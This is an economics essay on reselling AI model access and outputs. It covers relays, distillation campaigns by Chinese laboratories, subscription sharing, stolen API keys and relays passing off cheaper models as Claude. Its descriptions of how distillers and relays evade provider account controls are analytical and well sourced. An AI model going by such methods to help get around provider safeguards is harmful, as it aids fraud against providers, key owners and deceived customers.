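If Ann runs a pottery herself, she can use the method instead of selling it. Other potters can then copy it at some expense, or buy it from her. Henry and Ponce (2011), in *Waiting to Imitate*, found that the prospect of resale can protect such an inventor. The first imitator to obtain the knowledge can resell it, so each imitator waits for another to go first, expecting to buy it cheaply afterward. While they all wait, the inventor has the market to herself. She therefore offers contracts that let imitators resell. According to the abstract of a working-paper version, her profits typically increase with the number of potential imitators.

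Henry and Ruiz-Aliseda show how long the wait might be in a related model without licences. Two imitators remain, and each would earn profits worth Π (pi) in total once everyone has the technology. Whoever goes first pays a cost c to work out how it is made, and doesn't find it worthwhile to protect what he has learned, so the other copies it free. Waiting costs an imitator r(Π − c) a year in delayed profit, but he saves c if his rival moves first. These balance when each enters at an average rate of

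r(Π − c)/c

per year. Suppose r is 0.1 and Π is $1 million. If copying costs $500,000, the first imitator enters after five years on average. If it costs $10,000, he enters after about 18 days.

Inventors can make copying harder. Chipmakers, for example, encase circuits in epoxy so that opening them destroys the electronics. Henry and Ruiz-Aliseda found that inventors tend to earn most from protection that is expensive and doesn't work very well. When protection is expensive, an imitator doesn't protect his own copy, so everyone after him copies for free, and nobody wants to go first. If protection is cheap, early imitators may buy it too and rush into the market together.

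None of this helps a seller who can profit only by selling the information. The monopoly it gives the inventor is also temporary, and very short if copying costs almost nothing.

### Goods that buyers can't copy

Resale has different effects when there is only one item and the reseller has to give it up. In *Monopoly with resale*, Calzolari and Pavan studied a monopolist who sells a durable good, such as a painting or a radio spectrum licence. They found that resale to outsiders who can't take part in the original sale always raises her revenue, because buyers add what they expect to earn from resale to what they are willing to pay.

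The seller may do better still by sometimes refusing to sell. Suppose a dealer values a painting at either $20,000 or $60,000, and the lower value is three times as likely. A collector who values it at $100,000 can buy only from him, and she makes a single offer without knowing which value is his. If she offers $60,000, he always accepts and she gains $40,000. If she offers $20,000, he accepts three times in four and she gains $80,000 when he does, or $60,000 on average. She therefore offers $20,000.

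Now suppose the seller always supplies a high-value dealer but supplies a low-value one only a third of the time. A dealer who has the painting is then equally likely to be of either kind. The low offer gains the collector only $40,000 on average, the same as the high offer of $60,000, so she is willing to make the high one. The low-value dealer can therefore expect more from resale and will pay more for his chance of getting the painting. The seller has to weigh this higher payment against the sales she gives up.

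Calzolari and Pavan found that when bidders can resell to one another, the seller never earns more than she would in the best auction without resale, and she often earns less. The best auction without resale sometimes awards the item to somebody who doesn't value it most, in order to make people bid higher. Bidders who can trade afterwards can undo that allocation, and they take this into account when they bid. Resale doesn't hurt the seller in an example where the winner always sets the resale price. She can use the winner as a middleman, who charges the other bidder a high price and passes the proceeds to her through his own bid.

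In all these cases, reselling the item means giving it up, so there is never more than one seller at a time, whereas Ann and Bob can both keep selling the method.

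## Does the result hold for AI models sold through an API?

A combination of conditions keeps Ann from earning much by selling her kiln method. Only Ann has the method at the start, but Bob can copy it for free, and Carl values it as much as Bob does. The method never changes, no court will enforce a promise not to resell it, and all three can trade with one another. Whether an AI provider is in the same position depends on what its customers resell.

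| Assumption | Output | Access | Distilled copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers can copy the good for free | Yes | No, the provider computes every answer | Partly: training costs money once, and each later answer costs computing |
| All buyers value it equally | Rarely, since most answers suit one customer | No, needs and budgets vary | No, but many users want similar abilities |
| The good doesn't change | Yes, though some outputs go stale | No, providers keep replacing their models | The copy stays as it is while the original improves |
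| One seller has it at first | Often, though a rival's model may produce something similar | No, rivals sell access to similar models | No, distillers can choose among several models |
| Nobody can enforce a ban on resale | Providers mostly don't ban it | Partly, since the provider can close accounts it identifies | Largely true of distillers who hide or work abroad |
| All buyers can trade with each other | Some can, but many outputs are confidential | Yes, through relays | Yes if the owner publishes the model |

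The result depends on free copying. If Bob had to pay Ann again for every copy he passed on, he couldn't undercut her. Ali and colleagues' proof doesn't require equal values or a single seller at the start. With two initial sellers, Ann does even worse, because the first sale also brings in almost nothing.

### Outputs: free to copy, but often with only one buyer

AI models generate most answers for a specific request, so a saved answer may have only one possible buyer, even though copying it costs nothing. In that case, the theorem implies no loss for the seller, because she can still earn a share of what one buyer would pay.

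Other outputs have many buyers. Suppose a customer spends $5,000 on tokens to have a model write an accounting program, then sells the program to 1,000 firms for $50 each. The provider receives $5,000 and the customer receives $50,000. The provider has lost far less than another 999 payments of $5,000, because hardly any of those firms would have spent that much on tokens. If ten of them would have, the provider has lost $50,000 in revenue, minus the cost of the computing those sales would have required.

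Buyers can also ask the model again themselves, which limits what an output can sell for. Nobody will pay $5 for a repair that the model would produce again for 36 cents, unless it takes skill to write the request or check the answer. So the outputs worth reselling are mostly those that needed many attempts or expert checking, or that the buyer has no way to request. For example, an unvetted user can't get an exploit from a restricted model for the price of the tokens, so a vetted customer could charge him far more for it.

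A newly found software flaw differs somewhat from the kiln method. It is worth much less to an attacker once the software's maker repairs it, and the repair probably comes sooner if many attackers are using the flaw. An attacker who buys knowledge of a flaw therefore has some reason to keep it to himself, like Bob when Carl's pottery is in the same town. The theorem fits defenders better, because a company that has protected its own computers against the flaw loses nothing when another company does the same.

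Datasets may be the best example of an output with many buyers, and some datasets consist of conversations with AI models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes how SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. The transcripts came from apps and routing services that had recorded their users' conversations. Relays often do the same, without their users' knowledge. The provider gets paid at most once for each exchange, but any number of laboratories can buy the transcript and train on it.

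### Access: the reseller has to buy every answer

Let P be the provider's price for a million tokens and c the cost of computing them. In the code repair example, 25,000 tokens sold for 36 cents and cost 10 cents to compute, so P is $14.40 and c is $4.

Suppose a relay buys a billion tokens at the list price and uses them to answer its own customers' questions. The provider takes in $14,400, spends $4,000 and keeps $10,400, the same as if those customers had bought the tokens directly. For q million tokens, the provider's margin is (P − c)q either way.

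Competition between relays doesn't change this. Bob could sell the kiln method for almost nothing because another copy cost him nothing. A relay that pays the list price loses money on every million tokens it sells for less than $14.40. Competing relays might push the price down to about $14.40, but they can't keep selling below it.

Ali and colleagues note that the best trading network for a seller of information is a star, in which every buyer trades with the seller and none trade with each other. An AI provider's customers can trade with each other through relays, but each new answer must still come from the provider's servers. If the provider charges full price for each new answer, it is nearly as well off as in a star.

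The result depends on the relay paying list price for each token. If the relay uses a flat subscription, promotional credit or a stolen API key, each extra token costs it little or nothing, so it can undercut the provider.

### What the provider loses even at list price

Resale makes it harder to charge different customers different prices. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial services that sell access to AI models, observes that providers typically price their APIs for enterprise customers and that individual researchers and students may be unable to afford them. A provider might therefore want to offer students a discount.

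Suppose businesses would pay up to $14.40 per million tokens and students up to $6, each group wants a billion tokens, and the provider's cost is $4 per million. If the provider can charge each group a different price, its profit is $10,400 from businesses and $2,000 from students. If students can resell, businesses will buy from them at a little over $6, so the provider has to choose one price for everybody. Its profit is $4,000 at $6 and $10,400 at $14.40, though students buy nothing at the higher price. It therefore drops the student discount and loses $2,000 of its $12,400 profit, or about 16%.

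By comparison, Ann can lose nearly everything from resale. The provider can always charge a single price and still earn the rent it could earn without special offers. In this example, the students bear much of the loss.

Discounts for large customers create the same problem. A company that negotiates 30% off pays $10.08 per million tokens and could resell them for $12. If a customer who would have paid full price buys from that company instead, the provider keeps $6.08 per million tokens instead of $10.40.

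Customers can sometimes get around price differences without reselling anything. In an example from *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* (2026), a seller offers two versions of a sales forecast. The better version has a random error with a variance of 1 and costs $500. The worse one has a variance of 2 and costs $200. If the errors are independent, a customer can buy the worse version twice and average the two forecasts. The average has a variance of 1, so the customer gets the better version's accuracy for $400. To prevent this, the seller has to raise the price of the worse version to at least $250 or cut the price of the better one.

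*Computational Arbitrage in AI Model Markets* applies a similar idea to language models. An intermediary asks a cheap model to solve a problem repeatedly until an answer passes a test, then sells that answer for less than a more capable model would cost. This only works if somebody can check the answers cheaply. In the paper's tests on real faults in open-source software projects, using two Qwen coding models of different sizes, this kind of arbitrage was viable. Suppose, for illustration, that the better model fixes a fault for $2, while the cheap one costs 20 cents per attempt and succeeds one time in four. A fix then costs the intermediary 80 cents on average, and it could sell the fix for $1.50. The better model's provider loses a sale, but the cheap model's provider receives the full price of every attempt, including the failures.

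Relays also differ from the provider in quality. A customer sees only the text that comes back, so he can't easily tell whether it came from the model he paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* deals with this kind of deception by unofficial sellers. The number of tokens billed is also hard to verify. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how a dishonest provider could overcharge by reporting several tokens for the word "Morocco" when the model had produced it as one. A relay could presumably do the same. Businesses that care about reliability therefore have reason to keep buying directly, even if a relay is somewhat cheaper.

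The analysis so far assumes that the provider has spare computing capacity. If its servers are full, a forwarded request may displace or delay another customer's. The real cost of answering it is then whatever the displaced customer would have paid, rather than $4 per million tokens. *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (2025) models providers that set prices and apps that decide where to send their requests. Its model fit usage data from 13 providers and eight coding apps better when it allowed for congestion, which suggests that slow service drives customers elsewhere. A relay paying list price still does the provider no harm, since it pays as much as the customer it displaced, but a relay paying less does more harm when capacity is scarce.

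The provider also can no longer choose whom it serves. In the calculations above this costs it nothing, because a billion tokens bring in $10,400 no matter who reads the answers.

### Distillation: using the service to build a rival

Distillation comes closest to the theorem, because the buyer ends up with something that can answer new questions without the provider.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. It said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic attributed the campaigns using network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. Some requests matched the public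 profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

The laboratories concentrated on Claude's strengths, such as coding and multi-step tool use. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which is more useful for training than the answer alone. Individual requests could look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis, and says the pattern becomes clear only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

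The cost of the 16 million exchanges depends on their length, which Anthropic didn't give. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. The code repair example uses 25,000 tokens, of which 20,000 are input, and costs 36 cents at the prices of Claude Fable 5.2. With the same mix of input and output, an exchange of 10,000 tokens costs 14.4 cents. The table applies these two costs to the February campaigns and to a larger one by Alibaba that Anthropic reported in September.

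| Laboratory | Exchanges | Estimated cost at list price |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (February report) | 150,000 | $22,000 to $54,000 |
| Moonshot AI (February report) | 3.4 million | $0.5 million to $1.2 million |
| MiniMax (February report) | 13 million | $1.9 million to $4.7 million |
| Alibaba (May to July 2026) | 151 million | $22 million to $54 million |

The three February campaigns together come to roughly $2 million to $6 million. This estimate is rough because the laboratories used earlier models, which may have had different prices, and because a different mix of input and output tokens would change the result a good deal. If all the tokens had been output, 16 million exchanges of 25,000 tokens would have cost $16 million. Even that is a small sum for a company that trains large AI models.

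The provider may not have received it either. Anthropic reports that the networks of false accounts used stolen credit cards and stolen API keys. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) reports that distillers also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

The provider is worse off than Ann in one respect. Ann knows that Bob is buying the kiln method, so she can bargain for a price based on what it is worth to him. A distiller pretends to be an ordinary customer and pays, at most, the ordinary price. If 16 million exchanges helped him build a model worth $500 million, the provider would still get only a few million dollars.

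Even a distiller who pays in full leaves the provider worse off once the copied model has diverted more requests than went into training it, assuming the provider's prices don't change. In the code repair example, the provider earns a rent of 26 cents per request, so 16 million exchanges bring in $4.2 million. If the copy later takes away 16 million requests of the same kind, the provider loses the same amount. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate it takes less than six days to reach 16 million, whereas customers may use the finished copy for months.

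### How much ability does the copy acquire?

This sum matters only if the copy is good enough to win customers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reviews the evidence, which it calls patchy. Some of it comes from DeepSeek, which used the outputs of R1, its early reasoning model, to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 72.6% and 62.1% after being trained this way. One with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9% and 33.8%.

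Epoch AI estimates that distillation can let a laboratory reach a given level of ability with several times less computing. The saving was several-fold on GPQA but a hundredfold or more on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, so a laboratory that wants one narrow ability can save much more than one that wants a good general model. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may do well on the tests they trained for and worse elsewhere, and it doubts that distillation can make up for having a tenth of a leading company's computing power.

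Distilling a model doesn't take much data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. Lambert estimates that the February campaigns involved 150 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all of them in those by MiniMax and Moonshot. By comparison, one of the training datasets for Olmo 3, an openly published model he worked on, has 20 billion. He thought that 150 billion tokens or more could meaningfully improve a model, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference.

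This also affects how much a provider gains by blocking most of a campaign. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. At Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, 1% of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still contain 15 to 38 billion tokens. That is several times the amount used to distil R1, although newer models and longer tasks may need more.

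Researchers disagree about how much distillation contributes to the finished models. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, grants that outputs from leading models give a new model a good start in reasoning, but doesn't think Chinese laboratories would slow down much without them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending distillation would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent laboratories more than big technology companies that have their own data.

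Lambert's main reason for doubt is that laboratories increasingly improve their models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its own successes and failures. Most of the computing goes into generating these attempts, and the model has to generate them itself, so another model's answers can't replace them. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert adds that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. Teams building open models have had trouble switching to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller model works better. He expects distillation to matter less over time, though it can still help a laboratory enter a field where it is far behind.

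The three American agencies take the opposite view. They call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and say it has made development considerably faster and cheaper. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the real cost of the distilled data. The agencies state that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, while Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect Kimi K3.

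The agencies may have evidence about accounts and traffic that outsiders lack. But in their advisory they argue largely from the size of the campaigns, which is better evidence of what the laboratories wanted than of what they gained. The agencies are also careless about dates, listing GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, though OpenAI didn't release it until August 2025. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the training exchanges contained little about either.

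The effort that laboratories put into distillation is some evidence that it is useful. Alibaba moved its traffic to a second set of accounts when Anthropic closed the first, and MiniMax set up a relay through a shell company, apparently to collect its users' conversations with American models. But the data costs so little compared with training a leading model that laboratories would do this even for a modest improvement.

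Lambert's argument doesn't rule out large losses for providers either. A distilled model can take customers from the original without matching it, as long as it is cheaper and good enough for their work.

### What a copy does to the price

The owner of a distilled model still has to pay to run it, so competition between the copy and the original pushes the price towards the cost of computing rather than towards zero.

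*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proposes a platform on which providers compete for users' requests, each with a required level of quality. Nearly all requests go to the cheapest provider that meets the standard. That provider's average profit per request approaches the difference between its cost and that of the next-cheapest qualified provider.

Suppose the original costs $4 per million tokens to run and an equally good copy costs $5. The original's price falls from $14.40 to about $5, and its margin from $10.40 to about $1. The provider loses about 90% of its margin, compared with the total loss that the theorem predicts. If customers would pay $6 more for the original because it makes fewer mistakes, the provider can charge about $11 and keep about $7. Such differences in quality probably protect providers more than differences in cost do, so it matters how much of the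 original's ability a copy gains through distillation.

The copy's owner may also lack the computers to serve many customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If the copy can serve only a tenth of the market, the provider can let those customers go and keep charging the rest $14.40. It then loses a tenth of its rent, instead of the nine-tenths it would lose by matching the copy's price.

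This protection disappears if the distiller publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Unlike access, weights are fully replicable, so any cloud company with enough computers can sell answers from the copy and compete on price, even if it had no part in the distillation. These companies pay nothing for the weights, but they still pay to compute the answers.

Providers also keep replacing their models. Suppose a provider sells a new model for six months before releasing a better one, and a distilled copy appears after four months. The provider then earns its full rent for four of the six months. If copying took only one month, it would earn its full rent for one. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustrative length for a training run, and leading companies keep improving their own models during that time.

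But distillers can start again with each new model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Alibaba used Claude's outputs for three successive versions of Qwen. Repeated copying keeps the rival a certain distance behind and shortens how long each new model earns its full rent.

The provider can also keep its best model off the market. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or its predecessor, which weren't available to the public. Withholding a model protects its abilities but gives up most of its potential customers, much as Ann could protect her method by using it only in her own kiln.

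### Rents that competition would take anyway

The theorem assumes that Ann has a monopoly and describes how resale affects her profit. AI providers have less monopoly profit to lose, because several companies sell access to strong models and a customer who finds one too expensive can try another. The formula in *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* implies that a provider earns almost no rent when an equally good rival has only slightly higher costs, even if there is no resale.

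Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, hold prices down further. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price. A company could also run one of Meta's mid-sized Llama 3 models on rented computers for around $15,000 a month, which limits what a provider can charge a heavy user for similar work. According to the paper, DeepSeek has anchored API prices in China since early 2025, even for users who never switched to it, because sellers know those users could switch.

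Despite competition, the best models still sell for more than they cost to provide, and providers have ways of keeping customers. For example, a model working on a long task builds up stored context on the provider's servers, which the customer loses by moving to another company. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* argues that this can make switching harder even as token prices fall.

So if a provider's margin shrinks from $10.40 to $3 per million tokens, resale explains only part of the drop. If competition from rivals would have cut the margin to $4 anyway, resale accounts for only $1 of the $7.40.

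In practice, nobody can neatly separate the effects of resale from those of ordinary competition, because some of the rival models may be products of resale. The American agencies say that DeepSeek trained V3, the model that undercut GPT-4o, partly on the outputs of American models. If distillation was essential to V3, some of the pressure that looks like ordinary competition is a delayed effect of distillation. If Lambert is right that distillation adds fairly little, DeepSeek would have produced a similar model anyway. Laboratories can also distill open-weight models, so they may now obtain some of an American model's abilities without sending it a request. A provider that blocked every distiller would still have to compete with the models that people have already downloaded.

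## Who gains and who loses money when access to a model is resold?

Whether the provider gains or loses money from a relay depends on where the relay gets its access. A relay that pays list price for every token is about as good for the provider as any other customer. But in 2026 many relays charged a tenth of the list price or less, so they almost certainly weren't paying list price themselves.

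### Suppliers, relays and buyers

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, an article by Qian published in the newsletter ChinaTalk in May 2026, describes the supply chain behind relays, which Chinese developers call "transfer stations". Almost everyone in the chain handles only one or two steps. Merchants obtain accounts with Anthropic and other providers in bulk. Relays forward their customers' requests through those accounts and bill the customers in yuan. Some customers buy wholesale and resell to individuals on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. If a provider shuts down one relay, the relay's suppliers and customers remain, so a replacement can open quickly.

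*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes another layer, the account pool, which combines dozens or hundreds of accounts and sells their capacity to relays. Many operators run both a pool and a relay.

Qian found that the buyers include students, professors, programmers, hobbyists and companies. Many are in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Relays are cheap, and they accept WeChat Pay and Alipay, whereas opening an account directly also takes a foreign credit card. *Real Money, Fake Models* found 92 papers from two leading 2024 conferences whose code used a language model's API, and 21 of them used at least one unofficial service.

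The provider's loss depends on why a customer uses a relay. If Anthropic refuses to serve a programmer in Shanghai, it loses no sale when she uses a relay. But it may lose a full-price sale when a programmer in Berlin uses one only for the discount. Neither Qian nor Lenhard estimates how many buyers are of each kind.

### How cheap is resold access?

Qian reports that relays usually charge 1 yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, and puts the discount at 70–90%. At roughly 7 yuan to the dollar, the buyer pays about 14% of the official price. Some relays charge 10%, or even 5%.

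Lenhard's figures are more extreme. He ranked 49 relays by their median discount from official prices, and the largest was 97.8%. The tenth largest was still 94.1%. One package offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, or about $61, so a dollar's worth of usage cost less than 2 cents. (Lenhard's article gives the rate as 13 cents of usage per dollar spent, but this seems to be a slip. A dollar's worth of usage cost 0.13 yuan.)

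Customers may save less than these advertised prices suggest. Qian notes that relays often move customers between accounts, which wipes out the stored context that providers bill at a much lower rate. A customer may then pay the full rate each time the same text is processed, so a 90% discount on each token can be a much smaller discount on a finished task.

The evidence is also informal. Qian relied on public discussions, desk research and private conversations. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, points out that Lenhard's main source was a single Chinese forum thread. Relays probably do advertise prices of about a tenth of the list price, but nobody has measured what the average customer pays.

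### How large is the market?

*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* (The Information, October 2026) describes a Beijing office building where six of roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other American models. Its source is one person who worked there. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, Lawfare, 2026) opens with the same building but cites The Information, so it doesn't independently confirm the count. It adds that resellers advertise openly on Taobao, Telegram and GitHub.

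Estimates for the whole country are vaguer. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), a news agency's summary of a Korean newspaper's report on the same investigation, puts the number of resellers in the tens of thousands. The Korean columnist Ahn (안, 2026), in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓*, gives The Information's estimate as thousands to tens of thousands.

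Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China...*, reports that researchers at the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning and later more than 80,000. These figures don't show how many businesses resell access, because one business can run many servers and a server may be shared by only a few friends. In one group of 304 relays, users in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes in eight days. Team Cymru couldn't read the traffic, and its volume gives little idea of what anybody paid.

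Payments are even harder to trace. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 relays and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets it suspected belonged to Chinese users rose in the days after American companies released new models. Customers may have been rushing to try them, but Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing such payments, says its data can't confirm the cause. An anonymous forum member quoted by Lenhard called distillation a multi-billion-yuan business but gave no evidence. None of these investigations gives a reliable figure for the market's total revenue or for providers' losses.

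### Where the access comes from

The table lists the main ways relays get access, for a provider with spare computing capacity. The provider can also lose profit on customers who would otherwise have bought directly, unless somebody pays list price for the usage.

| Source of access | Effect on the provider | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|
| Metered account at list price | Gains from new customers and is unaffected by the rest | Nobody |
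| Metered account with a discount | Gains from new customers, but gives the rest a discount they didn't need | Other discount customers, if the provider ends the offer |
| Subscription shared among many users | Loses if the computing costs more than the fee | Other subscribers, if the provider tightens usage limits |
| Free credits | Loses the cost of the computing | New users, if the provider cuts the offer |
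| Stolen API key, or another company's unprotected app | Gains, unless it refunds the bill | The owner of the key or app |
| Stolen card or unpaid bill | Loses the cost of the computing | The cardholder, if nobody reverses the charge |
| Cheaper model sold under a false name | Loses only customers who would have bought the real one | The relay's customer |

Some relays pay for their usage through metered accounts. According to IANS, resellers have set up companies outside China to sign enterprise agreements with Anthropic or with Amazon's cloud business.

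Suppose such a relay's customers use a billion tokens a month, at the earlier list price of $14.40 and computing cost of $4 per million tokens. The provider makes a profit of $10,400 a month on that usage. If 80% of the usage comes from people who couldn't have bought directly and 20% from people who would have, the provider would have made $2,080 without the relay. The relay therefore increases the provider's profit by $8,320 a month.

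If the relay had negotiated a 30% discount, the provider would earn $6,080, which is still $4,000 more than it would make without the relay. The provider would be worse off only if more than about 58% of the usage came from people who would otherwise have paid list price. Qian mentions relays that exploit corporate and educational discounts.

But neither of these relays could afford to sell tokens at a tenth of the list price. At $1.44 per million tokens, the first would lose $12.96 per million and the second $8.64. The very cheap relays must have another source of access or income.

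Shared flat-rate subscriptions seem to be an important source of resold access. Of the first 10,867 relays that Team Cymru found, 9,456 ran a program whose latest version can turn subscriptions into API access, though some of these relays may not use that feature.

*Half the 'AI APIs' You're Buying Are Lying to You*, by the pseudonymous gogoduck912 (2026), describes a typical arrangement in which five strangers each pay about $55 a month to share a $200 plan. The operator collects $275 and keeps $75, which falls to a margin of 15–20% after replacing the accounts that the provider closes. This arithmetic is plausible, but the article is not very reliable. Its claim that this business effectively died in January 2026 is hard to reconcile with what Team Cymru found in August and September.

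Suppose each of the five uses 20 million tokens a month. They pay $2.75 per million, 81% less than the list price, which is within Qian's range. The provider spends $400 on computing and receives $200, so it loses $200. If two of the five would otherwise have bought their own plans, the provider also misses out on $120 of profit from each, and is $440 worse off in total.

If each of them used only 5 million tokens, the computing would cost $100 and the provider would make $100, perhaps from people who would never have subscribed on their own. Sharing hurts the provider mainly by using up the part of the allowance that a single subscriber would leave unused.

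Subscriptions probably can't explain the deepest discounts. A relay that charges 2.2% of the list price would have to resell more than $9,000 of usage, measured at list price, from a $200 plan to recover the fee.

**Free credits.** Qian reports that suppliers open accounts in bulk to collect the $5 of credit that Anthropic gives new customers. At the prices above, $5 buys about 350,000 tokens, which cost the provider about $1.39 to compute. It is reasonable for the provider to spend that much for a chance to win a paying customer, but a relay that uses up a thousand of these credits costs it about $1,390 and may bring it no paying customers.

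Chinese companies are affected as well as American ones. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, searched GitHub for software that turns free access to AI websites and apps into an API, and found 513 projects drawing on 64 services. Developers had created 93% of those projects in 2026. About half drew on at least one of four websites: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese services DeepSeek and Qwen. Hou and colleagues counted software projects rather than sales, and many users may run the software only for themselves.

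Sometimes another company pays for the free access. Hou and colleagues cite a service that resold Claude using promotional credits from Amazon's cloud business. Amazon, rather than Anthropic, may bear that cost, depending on their contract. Hou and colleagues also cite a project that used the customer-support chatbot of Chipotle, a restaurant chain, to answer programming questions. Whoever supplied the chatbot's model could still charge Chipotle for those answers.

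When somebody steals an API key, the bill goes to the key's owner. If a thief runs up $1,000 of usage at the list price, the computing costs the provider about $278. The provider makes about $722 if the owner pays, and loses about $278 if it cancels the bill. A stolen credit card is worse for the provider, because the cardholder's bank can take back the payment after the provider has delivered the answers. Lenhard also describes customers who use their own cards and then dispute the charge.

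Techzine's *First large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports on a campaign that sold hijacked access to AI systems. Decoy systems set up by the security company Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Attacks were therefore frequent, but attacks on decoys are weak evidence of how much money real victims lost. Lenhard had heard of companies losing millions of dollars a day to abuse, but gives no names or accounts. Willison is wary of putting AI apps online for fear of such bills, and wants providers to let customers set a strict spending cap on each API key.

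**A cheaper model under a false name.** A relay can also save money by not using the advertised model at all. The researchers behind *Real Money, Fake Models* identified 17 unofficial services and tested three of them in depth. They compared the answers with those of known models, and 11 of the 24 connections they tested failed. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API but about 37% through the unofficial services. (Qian writes that the researchers audited all 17, which makes the finding sound more general than it is.)

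Failing the test doesn't prove fraud, since an unstable connection can also change a model's answers. The researchers had direct evidence of a substitute only where the answers matched those of another specific model.

When a relay substitutes another model for the one it advertises, the provider loses less than if the relay had resold real access, because the provider doesn't have to compute the answers. The provider loses money only if the customer would otherwise have bought the real model, though its reputation may suffer if the customer blames it for the bad answers. The buyer loses more, because he may think he is getting 90% off Claude while paying at least full price for a model he could have used legally. Because of substitution, relays' sales also overstate how much computing they take from the provider.

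### When the servers are full

These sums change if the provider is short of computing capacity, because a relay's requests may then displace paying customers' requests. The table compares the provider's monthly profit with and without each of the relays above. The second column of figures is for a provider with enough customers waiting to buy all of the displaced capacity at list price.

| Relay's source of access | Change in profit with spare capacity | Change in profit with full servers |
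|---|---|---|
| Metered, list price, 1 billion tokens | +$8,320 | $0 |
| Metered, 30% discount, 1 billion tokens | +$4,000 | −$4,320 |
| One shared $200 plan, 100 million tokens | −$440 | −$1,240 |
| A thousand $5 credits | −$1,390 | −$5,000 |

When the provider has spare capacity, even a relay with a discount brings in money, because most of the relay's customers are new. Once the provider's servers are full, it no longer matters whether those customers are new, because the provider could have sold the same tokens to somebody else for $14.40 per million.

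The last column is probably an upper limit, because a provider whose servers are busy may slow down its answers or tighten usage limits rather than turn customers away. Part of the burden then falls on other customers, who have to wait. Hou and colleagues similarly treat capacity reserved for eligible users as what providers need to protect.

Beijing's working day falls in the American evening and night, so a lot of relay traffic may arrive when American businesses are using the servers less. It would then displace few paying customers, although the provider might want the idle processors for its own research.

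### Selling the conversations

Besides access, relays can sell their users' recorded conversations as training data. Records of programming work are especially useful because they contain real problems and often show which solutions worked. Several Chinese developers have said that relays offer cheap access only to attract customers and make their real profit from the records. In May, Qian could not verify whether relays were selling the records systematically. Anthropic's September report that SenseTime had bought such records was stronger evidence, although it doesn't show how common these sales are or what the records cost.

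Suppose a relay buys tokens at the list price of $14.40 per million and sells them for $1.44. To break even, it has to earn the other $12.96 by selling its records. But a laboratory that wants Claude's answers can also send its own questions through a relay for $1.44 per million tokens. If laboratories would pay only that much for the records, the relay would have to sell each record to nine buyers.

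Laboratories may well pay more for genuine questions because they are more varied than invented ones. Even so, selling records probably adds to the profits of relays that already have cheap access, and is unlikely to support many that pay full price. If some relays do pay full price, charge their customers less, and cover the difference by selling records, the provider gains at first, because the buyers of the records subsidise the provider's sales and the relays' customers use more tokens than they would at the official price. The provider loses later if a laboratory uses the records to train a competing model.

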